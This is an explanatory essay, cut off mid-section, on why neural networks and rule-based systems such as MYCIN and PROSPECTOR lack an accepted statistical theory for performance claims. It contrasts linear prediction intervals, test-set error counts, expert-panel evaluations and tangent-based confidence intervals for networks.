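# Why there is no accepted theory of the evidence behind performance claims for neural networks and other non-linear models

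## What a performance claim is, and what linear statistics can say about one

An inference model is a system that takes in facts about a case and returns a conclusion or a prediction. Examples include a formula that estimates a car's fuel consumption from its length and weight, a set of if-then rules for diagnosing infections, and a neural network, which is a program with many numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. All inference models make mistakes. Anyone who wants to use one in a car, an aircraft or a hospital has to say how often it errs and how badly, and somebody else, often a regulator, has to decide whether to believe them.

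For linear models, statistics textbooks give a formula for the likely size of the error on each new prediction, provided a short list of assumptions holds. Neural networks, rule-based systems and many other models have no equally general counterpart. Engineers, statisticians and regulators have tried substitutes ranging from panels of human experts to mathematical proof, but they still disagree about which of these count as good evidence.

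A performance claim states that a model's error is below a given limit, for a given population of inputs, with a given confidence. A complete example is "This camera system misreads fewer than 1 in 100 speed-limit signs on motorways in daylight, with 95% confidence." The error measure is the share of signs misread, the limit is 1 in 100, the population is signs on motorways in daylight, and the confidence is 95%. The claim "99% accurate" is incomplete because it leaves out at least the population and the confidence.

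It is easy to choose the wrong error measure. The inference error for one input is the difference between what the model concludes and what is true. Over many inputs these errors form a distribution, which most claims reduce to one number, usually the average over the whole population, called the risk. If 1 person in 100 has a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is wrong only 1% of the time but misses every patient. Sometimes the usual measure has little to do with the harm. In 2018 an autonomous Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the car's perception software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. Counting wrongly labelled images would reveal little about this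 kind of danger, because it lay partly in the sequence of labels.

The population should match the system's operating domain, meaning the conditions and inputs its makers intend it for. Often it is just the data the developers managed to collect. Nobody can check every input, so a claim rests on a sample, which can differ from the population. Confidence describes the method rather than the model. A method with 95% confidence produces a limit that is too low in at most one use out of twenty.

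Real claims often lack some of these parts. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) gives the example of live facial recognition, whose promoters sometimes present performance figures without information on sampling, confidence intervals, the distribution of errors or results for different demographic groups.

### The linear model and its prediction interval

*What terminology do statisticians use to describe process models?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, divides a model into three components: a response to predict, a mathematical function of the inputs, and random errors that account for the gap between the function and the data. Under NIST's strict definition, a model includes the assumptions about the errors as well as the function, but the developer of a neural network usually delivers only the function.

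A linear model is a weighted sum of known functions, and the analyst estimates the weights from data. Balan, Hunt and Levermore (2021), in *Least Squares Fitting*, write it as β₁f₁(t) + β₂f₂(t) + … + βₘfₘ(t), where the f's are functions chosen in advance and the β's are the weights, or parameters. The functions can be curved. Weisstein, in *Linear Regression*, points out that fitting a polynomial counts as linear regression because "linear" refers to the parameters. So β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² is a linear model, while β₀ + β₁e^(β₂x) is not, because β₂ is inside the exponential. In a neural network, nearly all the parameters are inside nested non-linear functions.

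Rule-based systems fall on the non-linear side for a different reason. Take two rules: if the temperature is above 38 and the white-cell count is high, conclude infection; if infection and a recent operation, recommend a culture. The second rule can act only when the first has fired, so the contribution of "recent operation" depends on everything upstream, and the result is no weighted sum of separate terms. Nor did anyone estimate weights from data, since an expert wrote the thresholds down. (A plain points score, with fixed yes-or-no items and fitted points for each, would be linear. The chaining and the handwritten thresholds take a rule system out of the family.)

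For linear models, the classical theory asks for four things, which Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page of course notes, abbreviates as "LINE": the relation has the assumed linear form, the errors are independent, they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and they have equal variance everywhere. NIST's list also includes random sampling of the data from the process, and inputs that the observer records without error. Under the four conditions, a 95% prediction interval for a new observation is

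estimate ± t · s · √(1 + x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀)

Here x₀ is the list of term values for the new case, X is the table of term values for the data, with one row per case, and the prime marks a transpose. The typical size of the random errors is estimated by s, which is calculated from the scatter of the data about the fitted model. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is a little over 2 at the 95% level for a modest data set.

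The University of Wisconsin's *Prediction Intervals* separates two sources of prediction error, and each corresponds to a term under the square root. The 1 represents the new observation's scatter around the regression line, which no amount of data will reduce. The term x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀ represents the error in estimating the line, which comes from uncertainty about the weights and depends on the input x₀.

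*Prediction Intervals* (Brunner, 2020) proves the result in a few lines. If the true error variance is σ², the estimate for the new case is normally distributed around the true mean with variance σ²x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀. The new observation is normally distributed around the same mean with variance σ², and it is independent of the estimate because it played no part in the fitting. The difference between the two is therefore normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ²(1 + x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀). Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives a standard normal variable. Because σ is unknown, the analyst replaces it with s, which turns the normal distribution into a t distribution with n − k − 1 degrees of freedom, for n data points and k terms besides the constant. Rearranging gives the interval.

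The proof uses no approximations, so the interval is exact even for small samples. If someone repeatedly collected fresh data, fitted the model, and observed a new case at x₀, the resulting intervals would contain the new value 95% of the time. This coverage holds at the chosen input x₀, not just on average over all inputs. The interval needs no separate test data, because s and X come from the data used to fit the model.

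With a single input x, the matrix term becomes 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S, where x̄ is the mean input in the data and S is the sum of squared distances of the inputs from that mean. Suppose there are 20 points, s is 2, the mean input is 10 and S is 500. The multiplier t, with 18 degrees of freedom, is 2.10. At input 10, the half-width of the interval is 2.10 × 2 × √(1 + 0.05), or about 4.3. At input 30, the squared distance of 400 adds 400/500 = 0.8 under the root, and the half-width grows to 2.10 × 2 × √1.85, or about 5.7. The formula widens the interval as the input moves away from the data, so a separate warning about that distance is unnecessary.

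The interval may still be too narrow if the true relation is not a straight line. Suppose the 20 inputs are spread evenly around 10, from about 2 to 18, so that 30 is far outside them. Suppose also that the true relation is a straight line plus a small curved term, 0.02 × (x − 10)². Within the range of the data, the best straight line misses this curve by less than 1, against random scatter of 2, and a standard test for curvature would usually find nothing. At 30, however, the curved term is 8 and the fitted line is about 7.5 too low. The interval's half-width is still 5.7, so it would contain roughly 25% of new observations there instead of the intended 95%.

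An analyst who suspected the bend could add a squared term. The model would still be linear, so the formula would still apply. If s stayed the same, the half-width would rise only from 4.3 to 4.5 at input 10, but from 5.7 to about 17 at input 30. The same twenty points can give either figure at input 30, depending on which model the analyst assumed before looking at them. Penn State therefore restricts the formula to inputs within the scope of the model, and NIST advises caution with any prediction outside the observed range.

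Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, distinguishes statistical uncertainties, whose distribution is known, from systematic uncertainties, which are all the others. The scatter in the example is statistical, while the possibility of a wrong model is systematic. An analyst can estimate systematic uncertainties only by making further assumptions. According to Scorzato, this is true of both traditional science and machine learning, and the difference is one of degree, because networks are far more flexible and have far more parameters. In the example, one added term tripled the half-width at input 30. A sufficiently large network can approximate practically any curve, so, as Scorzato observes, one could choose any value at 30, add it to the data, and find parameter values that fit all of it. This is one of several difficulties in extending the linear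 formula to networks.

### Counting errors on a test set

A statistician could reasonably object that the contrast is exaggerated. A simple, exact theory of error applies to any model and doesn't require knowing the model's form.

Take a finished model and let p be the share of the population on which it errs. (If errors come in sizes, choose a tolerance and count anything beyond it as an error.) Now assemble a test set, which is a collection of cases with known answers that played no part in training, by drawing n cases from the population independently and at random. Independent sampling means that the draw of one case has no influence on the draw of any other. Each case then has the same chance p of producing an error, and the total number of errors K follows the binomial distribution:

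P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The model may have two parameters or two hundred billion; only p and n appear.

The most useful special case is a test without any errors. Its probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance, and solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The answer is

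p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this limit is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as simple and very accurate for large n.

| Cases tested, no errors | Exact 95% limit on the error rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
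| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

Medicine used this rule long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995, citing Hanley, 1983) recommended it to surgeons because they tended to treat an operation with no complications so far as safe. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of nearly 3%. When errors do occur, the same distribution gives a higher limit. For 1,000 cases, the limit is 0.30% with no errors, about 0.47% with one, and about 1.05% with five.

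So, taken literally, the claim that non-linear models have no theory of error is false. The objection is strong and has shaped practical proposals. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), a paper on certifying machine learning in aerospace, builds its framework on a statistical verifier that works for any type of model. Error counts can also show that a model performs badly. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reported that the celebrated image and speech recognisers of its day had failure rates orders of magnitude above what certifiers usually accept in critical systems, even on the same kind of inputs they were trained on.

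O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook summary, lists three conditions: independent events, only two possible outcomes, and a constant probability. Developers often break them. For example, ten thousand video frames from ten drives are far from independent. Neighbouring frames show the same street in the same light, so a model that fails on one will probably fail on the next, and the effective sample size may be closer to ten.

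Reusing a test set also undermines the calculation, which assumes that the model was fixed before anyone saw the test. Suppose a team tries twenty versions, each with a true error rate right at the limit, so that each has a 5% chance of a clean run. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one version comes through clean is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the team will publish that version. Much of the work on deep networks relies on the same few image collections. Scorzato argues that, strictly speaking, anyone who has read a paper reporting results on one of them and then designs a new network should test it on something else, though he concedes that this is hard to do in practice.

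### Four questions that the count leaves open

The binomial limit is sound when the test set is fresh, random and sufficiently large, but it applies only to this model's average error rate on cases like the test cases.

A patient or a pilot wants to know how likely the model is to be wrong in the case at hand. An error rate of 0.3% could mean a 0.3% chance of error on every input, or certain failure on three inputs in a thousand and no errors on the rest. The linear interval applies to the individual input, but it requires an assumption about the form of the relationship between input and output. The binomial count doesn't need that assumption, but it gives only the average error rate. A user also can't simply rely on the confidence score that a network attaches to its answer. Scorzato cites the well-known adversarial examples, images that look the same to a person as correctly classified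 ones but that networks misclassify with a stated confidence above 99%.

A related difficulty is that a random test set contains few rare inputs. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 shows an unusual and dangerous situation, such as a person lying in the road. A random test set of 3,000 cases will contain about three of them. If the model makes no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on its overall error rate is 0.1%, but the limit for the dangerous situation alone is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Collecting extra examples helps only with situations developers have thought of, and the amount of testing needed for very rare failures soon becomes impractical.

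Another difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers tested a model and the inputs it receives in use. The National Academies describe models that lose accuracy when images come from another make of MRI scanner, and systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease that do poorly on data from other hospitals. They also describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to the human champions after someone altered the racetrack a little. The binomial calculation covers only the population that supplied the sample, so no number of laps on the original track would have given a limit for the altered one.

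Linear models have some protection here, but it is easy to overrate. If the new inputs lie further out, the interval widens and remains correct as long as the model's form is correct. But if the relation itself has changed, so that the same input now goes with a different outcome, the formula cannot account for the change any more than the count can. The University of Wisconsin's derivation explicitly assumes that the additional observation follows the same model as the sample.

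The literature is divided on how badly networks perform under distribution shift. The Royal Statistical Society warns that performance can degrade "quickly and unpredictably", while *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* argued that it declines only gradually as inputs grow less familiar. Both may be right about different systems and different shifts. The disagreement matters for a safety argument because a gradual decline leaves time for a monitor to detect it, while a sudden one may not.

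Retraining is the last of the four. The limit applies only to one fixed model. Updating the model, even with better data, produces a different function with its own unknown p, and the earlier clean run is evidence only about the old model. An update can lower the average error while breaking cases that used to work. Refitting a linear model gives a new interval from the same formula with no extra work, but a developer who retrains a network needs fresh test cases or an argument for why the old ones still count.

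### What a regulator needs from a safety case

Conventional engineering addresses such questions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the National Academies, decades of safety engineering have produced methods for modelling, analysing and measuring systems to reach "a societally acceptable level of safety". In aerospace, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. *Formal and Practical Elements* explains why this tracing fails for learned models. Training sets the parameters automatically, and their values usually correspond to no physical requirement, so an inspector cannot trace requirements to them.

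The argument then depends more on measured performance, and a regulator needs all four parts of the claim stated and justified. The developer has to define the operating domain and show that the test cases were drawn from it approximately at random. The error measure has to track the harm (in the Uber case, late braking matters more than the labels on single images), and the limit has to follow from how much of that harm is tolerable. The developer also needs separate evidence for rare but dangerous situations and for the method of detecting when the system has left its domain, as well as a rule for which updates require new tests. The Royal Statistical Society asks for much of this. It wants regulators to adopt a common statistical framework that includes uncertainty, subgroups and robustness, and it wants clear evidence of performance under distribution shift for any high-stakes deployment.

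Adding the upper limits on separate failure rates can overstate the total risk. Suppose a system fails if either of two components fails, and each has passed its own independent test of 1,000 cases without error. Adding their 95% limits of about 0.3% each gives 0.6%. But the two clean runs together justify a 95% limit of about 0.3% on the sum, because both tests are unlikely to mislead at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%. A regulator who compares one system's added-up limits with another's directly measured rate may reject the safer system.

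Finally, anyone making the case has to defend its assumptions. Scorzato argues that every error estimate depends on some assumptions that no data can fully justify; Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found where they fail. A straight line fitted to twenty points requires only a few assumptions, and a regulator can check most of them with a few plots. For a network that interprets road scenes, the assumption is that future scenes will resemble the test set in every respect that affects the network, and its developers cannot say which respects those are.

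## MYCIN and PROSPECTOR: judging rule-based systems against experts

Rule-based expert systems were a leading form of AI in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert wrote each step from facts to conclusion and another expert can read it, so these systems look easier to judge than neural networks. Two of the best known were MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on drugs for serious infections, and PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration from the research institute SRI. Their developers still had to find out how often the advice was wrong, because they could not tell from the rules.

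### From chained rules to a certainty factor

A typical MYCIN rule has conditions, a conclusion and a certainty factor, which is a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the conditions count against or for the conclusion. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the project, the team added certainty factors because the medical experts kept using words such as "suggests" when they explained their reasoning.

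The program works backwards from a question. To find out which organism is causing an infection, it looks for rules that draw conclusions about organisms, then for rules that establish the conditions of those rules, until it reaches facts that it can ask the doctor for. It then works forward along the chain, multiplying the certainty of each rule's conditions by the rule's own factor. If a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the program uses the certainty of the least certain one. Suppose B is certain, B suggests C with a factor of 0.4, C suggests D with 0.7, and D suggests E with 0.7. Then E receives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.196. MYCIN treats anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, so this line of reasoning stops there.

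When two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, the combined factor is

a + b(1 − a)

With 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the second rule halves the doubt left by the first.

It is tempting to read the result as an 80% chance of being right. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed why it isn't one. Under the designers' own definition, a supporting factor is the share of the initial doubt that the evidence removes:

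CF = 1 − (1 − P(h|e)) / (1 − P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. A factor of 0.8 therefore means a probability of about 80% for a disease that started at 1%, but 90% for a disease that started at 50%. A program that ranks hypotheses by certainty factor can therefore put a less probable one first. In Adams's example, one hypothesis rises from 80% to 90% and gets a factor of 0.5, while another rises from 20% to 80% and gets 0.75.

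The MYCIN team defended certainty factors by arguing that each of the many possible organisms is improbable at the outset, and that a certainty factor nearly equals the probability when the starting probability is small. But the program used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where at least one answer must have a starting probability of 50% or more.

The combination formula also depends on assumptions that restrict the factors an expert may choose, and nobody warned the experts about this when they assigned factors to rules one at a time. Adams derived the formula from probability theory by assuming that the two findings are independent of each other, both among all patients and among those without the disease. The matching formula for evidence against a disease requires independence among those who have it. For example, a disease might have a starting probability of 50%, with one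 finding that raises it to 80% and another that raises it to 75%. By the definition above, their factors are 0.6 and 0.5. If the findings were independent among all patients and also among patients with the disease, the two together would raise the probability to 0.8 × 0.75 / 0.5, or 120%, which is impossible.

Few of the factors came from measured frequencies. According to the project's chapter, most of them mixed probability with the harms and benefits of treatment. For example, the rules for a burned patient gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 could also mean either a precise 20% increase in probability or a vague association that the rule's author was only 20% sure of. An outsider comparing the factors with hospital records would not know which frequency to look up.

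PROSPECTOR stayed closer to probability theory. For each piece of evidence, it takes the probability of finding that evidence if the conclusion is true, divides it by the probability of finding it if the conclusion is false, and multiplies the odds of the conclusion by the result. Suppose the odds of an ore deposit start at 1 to 99, and a geologist makes one observation that is 20 times as likely where there is a deposit and another that is 5 times as likely. The odds become 100 to 99, or about 50%. This is correct if the observations are independent of each other among sites with a deposit and also among sites without one. Often the evidence is itself uncertain, because the geologist is unsure or because it is the conclusion of an earlier rule. PROSPECTOR then interpolates between the answers it would give if the evidence were certainly present and if it were certainly absent, an ad hoc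 method that does not follow from the independence assumptions.

### Ten patients with meningitis

MYCIN's certainty factors could not serve as error rates, so its developers compared its advice with that of doctors. An earlier study of blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded comparison on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). Doctors treating meningitis often have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism.

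A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. They had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment for every case from written summaries. The treatments the hospital had actually given made a tenth set of prescriptions.

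Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. The judges received the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that a computer had produced some of them. Each judge first wrote down his own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

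| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight judges | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
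| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, and matching Stanford's specialists on hard cases is impressive. But it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and on majority approval it only tied with the hospital's doctors. Yu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but their test compares all of them at once, including the student, so it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists.

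The 800 ratings also provide fewer than 800 independent observations, because eight evaluators rated the same prescription for the same patient. By the binomial calculation for a test set, three rejected prescriptions in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rejection rate of up to 61%, and ten cases without a missed organism are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. Strictly, even these limits don't apply, because nobody drew the cases at random. Yu and colleagues argue that consecutive admissions might have included too few kinds of meningitis to test either the program or the doctors properly. That is a good reason for choosing hard and varied cases, but the result doesn't estimate the error rate on the patients a hospital normally admits. They name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, and mention several hundred other cases on which the program had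 also done well.

The judges measured agreement with their own opinions, and they often disagreed with one another. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin. Four judges had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted to add a second one and rejected the recommendation, so the case counted against MYCIN. Yet all three prescriptions that failed to win a majority would have worked against the organism that the laboratory later identified.

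Counting missed organisms is a more objective measure, but a doctor can score well on it by prescribing everything. The hospital's physicians missed nothing, partly by giving two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one. The judges could penalise such overprescribing in their ratings. Neither measure is a simple count of errors for this kind of decision.

In 1979 two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, used the same ten cases to test the certainty factors. They rounded the factors in all the rules to coarser and coarser scales and reran the program. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 available, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. One antibiotic covers many organisms, so the treatment can be right even when the diagnosis has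 changed. MYCIN's good ratings are therefore weak evidence that its certainty factors were correct, since very different factors would have led to most of the same prescriptions.

### Comparing the arithmetic with probability theory

Another way to judge such a system is to compare its arithmetic with a full probability calculation instead of with experts. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013) did this for four methods in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*. (The online edition is from 2013, but the work dates from the 1980s.) They generated 109 small artificial problems, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, and fixed the probability of every combination so that they knew the exact right answer. For each problem, they varied the certainty of each piece of evidence over five levels, which gave 25 questions.

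Earlier comparisons had taken the methods' parameters from their formal definitions. Wise and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people who build expert systems adjust the parameters until the system performs well. So they tuned every method to fit each problem as closely as possible, and the errors below are the lowest each method could achieve.

| Method | Parameters | Average error | Error on the worst problem |
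|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

The errors are root-mean-square differences in probability, so 0.048 is about five percentage points. The linear equation is a constant plus a weight for each piece of evidence. It did as well as MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, and did poorly on the same problems, although Wise and colleagues had included it as a baseline and expected it to come last.

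The reason is that all three methods effectively add up the separate contributions of the evidence. Suppose a conclusion has a probability of 10% without either finding, 20% with either one alone and 90% with both. Adding the two 10-point increases predicts 30% for both, which is 60 points too low. Wise and colleagues found that each method's error was close to 0.12 times this gap. For a 60-point gap, even a perfectly tuned MYCIN would be off by about seven percentage points on average.

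The independence model closes the gap with one extra number. It has a separate probability for each of the four combinations of evidence, and weights them as if the two pieces of evidence were unrelated. The result is a linear equation with an added term for the product of the two. The model is still linear by the definition used earlier, and it was several times as accurate as either expert system.

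Random problems usually violate PROSPECTOR's assumptions, so they may be an unfair test of it. In *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance*, another study of the same period, Wise (2013) also used a second set of problems that satisfy those assumptions exactly. He used a scale on which 1 is a perfect method, 0 is the linear equation and −1 is a method that ignores the evidence. PROSPECTOR's average score rose from 0.07 on the random problems to 0.52 on the second set. The independence model scored 0.86 on the random problems and 0.90 on the second set, even though the second set strongly violated that model's assumption.

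Wise explains that a method can go wrong in its assumptions about the evidence or in the formula it uses to update the conclusion. PROSPECTOR's assumptions were exactly right in the second set, so its remaining error came entirely from the interpolation for uncertain evidence. The independence model calculated exactly from a wrong assumption, and tuning compensated for most of the resulting error. Certifying a system by checking its assumptions is sensible in linear regression, because the coverage of the interval follows from them by a theorem. PROSPECTOR had no theorem linking its assumptions to the accuracy of its answers, and only testing revealed how large the errors were.

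These experiments involve only two pieces of evidence and a single step, whereas the programs' rule bases chain rules together and combine conditions with "and" and "or". Wise also tuned the methods against known right answers, which a doctor or a geologist doesn't have. Because the probabilities were invented, a perfect score would show only that a method calculates well, not that its rules fit real patients or rocks.

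Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, eventually moved to a different representation. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman set out the limits of certainty factors and argue for belief networks, which represent the dependencies between pieces of evidence within probability theory. Belief networks correct the way evidence is combined, but their probabilities still have to come from experts or data and can be wrong.

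### Checking the rules against one another

Because rules are explicit, a program can search them for mistakes before doctors use them to treat patients. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker built for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on drug doses in cancer treatment. The checker looks for rules that apply in the same situation but reach different conclusions, rules that duplicate or contain one another, and situations that no rule covers.

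The checker collects all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context and lays them out in a table. In one example, the dose of a drug depends on three conditions with two values each, so there are eight combinations. The table shows two rules that give different doses for the same combination, two that give the same dose for the same combination, and two combinations without any rule.

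While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker repeatedly found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) reports that a similar program, CHECK, exposed gaps that both the expert and the programmer had missed. Duplicate rules can do harm in a system with certainty factors. If someone enters a rule with a factor of 0.6 twice, the combined factor rises to 0.84 without any new evidence.

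Even so, a person has to interpret the results. For example, a missing rule for pregnant men is not a defect, and an expert may have written two overlapping rules on purpose. Of the inconsistencies checked for, Suwa and colleagues regard only conflicts between rules as certain to be errors.

A clean report shows that the rules are consistent and cover the listed combinations, but not that they are true. If the specialist had doubled every dose in the table, the checker would have found the same conflicts, duplicates and gaps, because it compares rules only with other rules. Suwa and colleagues note that an expert's knowledge may be partly wrong. The table also contains only the conditions somebody thought to include, so if kidney function affects the right dose and no rule mentions it, the checker has no row to mark as empty. Machine-checked proofs about neural networks, such as those for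 the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, also depend on whether people wrote down the right properties.

### The doctor as safeguard

Regulators did not then require an error rate for such programs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft software policy of the late 1980s largely exempted decision-support systems from active oversight if a competent person could intervene before the output affected anyone's health. The policy relied on the doctor, who was already licensed and responsible for the patient, to catch the program's mistakes.

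This approach changes the performance claim from how often the program is wrong to how often the doctor is wrong after reading its advice. The meningitis study did not measure this. Its judges assessed prescriptions on paper, and Yu and colleagues left the effect on patient care to later work in clinics.

Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN would be most valuable to physicians with limited experience of a particular infection, but these physicians are also the least likely to notice a bad recommendation. When a doctor asked, MYCIN could show the rules behind its advice. This helps the doctor catch a mistake that is visible in the rules, such as a condition that plainly doesn't fit the patient, but it helps less when a wrong rule looks reasonable.

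### Are systems with readable rules easier to assure?

The idea that explicit rules make a system easier to trust has returned in proposals for neural-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with rules or logic. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) argues that these hybrids are the most suitable candidate for safety-critical uses. He asks the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment in them over five years. He uses "performance guarantee" to mean that a model is accurate for its intended use and always gives the same output for the same input.

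Rules do make a system consistent. MYCIN would recommend penicillin for that meningococcal case every time, and four of the eight judges would still reject the recommendation. Accuracy is a separate matter. Carchidi wants a working group to set up a research agenda for new evaluation metrics specifically for safety-critical neural-symbolic systems, and there would be little need for such an agenda if the structure of these systems already showed how accurate they were.

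Rule-based systems also become harder to understand as rules accumulate. In 1976 members of the MYCIN team, who could all read every rule, disagreed by email about how the meningitis rules would behave as a set. Many of these rules had certainty factors of 0.2 or less and took effect only in combination. Clancey objected that no expert could weigh a single finding independently of its context, and that some combinations might make no medical sense even though each rule looked sensible alone. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without making the system worse. Victor Yu, who was writing the rules, regarded the findings as independent and was satisfied with how they combined.

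The best case for hybrids is narrower. A designer can add a rule that blocks tetracycline for any patient recorded as under eight, and an inspector can verify that no such prescription can leave the system. A network on its own has no place for such a rule. But the guarantee depends on the recorded age being correct, and in a hybrid the facts that the rules use often come from a network. If a car has a flawless rule to brake for pedestrians but its network fails to recognise 1 pedestrian in 200, the rule will not apply in those cases. Someone has to test the network to find that failure rate, because reading the rule will not reveal it.

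## Confidence intervals for a neural network's predictions

The exact interval for linear models works only when the model is a weighted sum, which a neural network isn't. But any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Statisticians had long used this fact to build approximate intervals for non-linear models, and in the 1980s and 1990s several tried to do the same for neural networks.

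### Replacing the model with its tangent

Suppose an analyst fits a curve f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, by non-linear least squares. This means choosing the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the data. Near the fitted values, a small change in the parameters changes the output by roughly the change in each parameter times the derivative of the output with respect to that parameter, added up over all parameters. This sum is linear in the changes, so the linear theory applies to it. Rivals and Personnaz (2000), in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, give the resulting interval as

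f(x₀; θ̂) ± t · s · √(z₀′(Z′Z)⁻¹z₀)

Here θ̂ is the fitted set of parameters, z₀ is the list of derivatives at the new input, and Z is the table of derivatives for the data, with one row per case. z₀ and Z replace x₀ and X in the linear formula, and t has n − q degrees of freedom for n cases and q parameters. The formula gives a confidence interval for the average outcome at x₀. A prediction interval for a single new observation has an extra 1 under the root, as in the linear case. The derivatives take little computation, because the usual training algorithm for networks can supply them.

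The interval is only as accurate as the straight-line approximation it relies on. For example, if the curve is e^(bx) and the fitted b is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, b probably lies between 0.3 and 0.7. At x = 2, the fitted value is 2.7. The tangent gives an interval from 1.6 to 3.8, fairly close to the 1.8 to 4.1 obtained by putting 0.3 and 0.7 into the curve itself. At x = 8, the fitted value is 55. The tangent gives an interval from −33 to 142, although the curve can never be negative, and the curve gives 11 to 270.

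With more data the standard error shrinks, so the line has to match the curve over a shorter distance. The method is therefore correct in the limit of very large data sets, but that doesn't establish how good it is with, say, fifty data points. Donaldson and Schnabel studied this by simulation in 1987. *The Computation and Use of the Asymptotic Covariance Matrix* (Boggs and Donaldson, 1989) reports their finding that intervals for single parameters were "reasonably good in practice" but that joint regions for all the parameters at once could be "very inadequate".

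*Diagnostics for Linearization Confidence Intervals in Nonlinear Regression* (Chen and Jennrich, 1995; online 2011) reports the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, meaning how often they contained the true value, for 40 parameters in 14 models, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each. Coverage was between 93.5% and 96.6% for 35 of the parameters and between 83.2% and 89.8% for the other five. An interval doesn't show whether its coverage is close to 95%, so Chen and Jennrich devised a curvature index that predicts the coverage. For the parameter with the lowest coverage, the index predicted 85.7%, against the simulated 83.2%.

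This is encouraging for curved models in general, but these models had two to four parameters. Chen and Jennrich also assume that different parameter values always give different curves, a property called identifiability, which neural networks don't have.

### Applying the tangent to networks

A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a curved function, such as the S-shaped tanh. Rivals and Personnaz first tested the tangent interval on data generated by a network with two hidden units and seven parameters, with random noise added. They fitted a network of the same form to 50 points. The variance from the formula was close to the true variance, which they estimated by repeating the experiment with 10,000 sets of noise.

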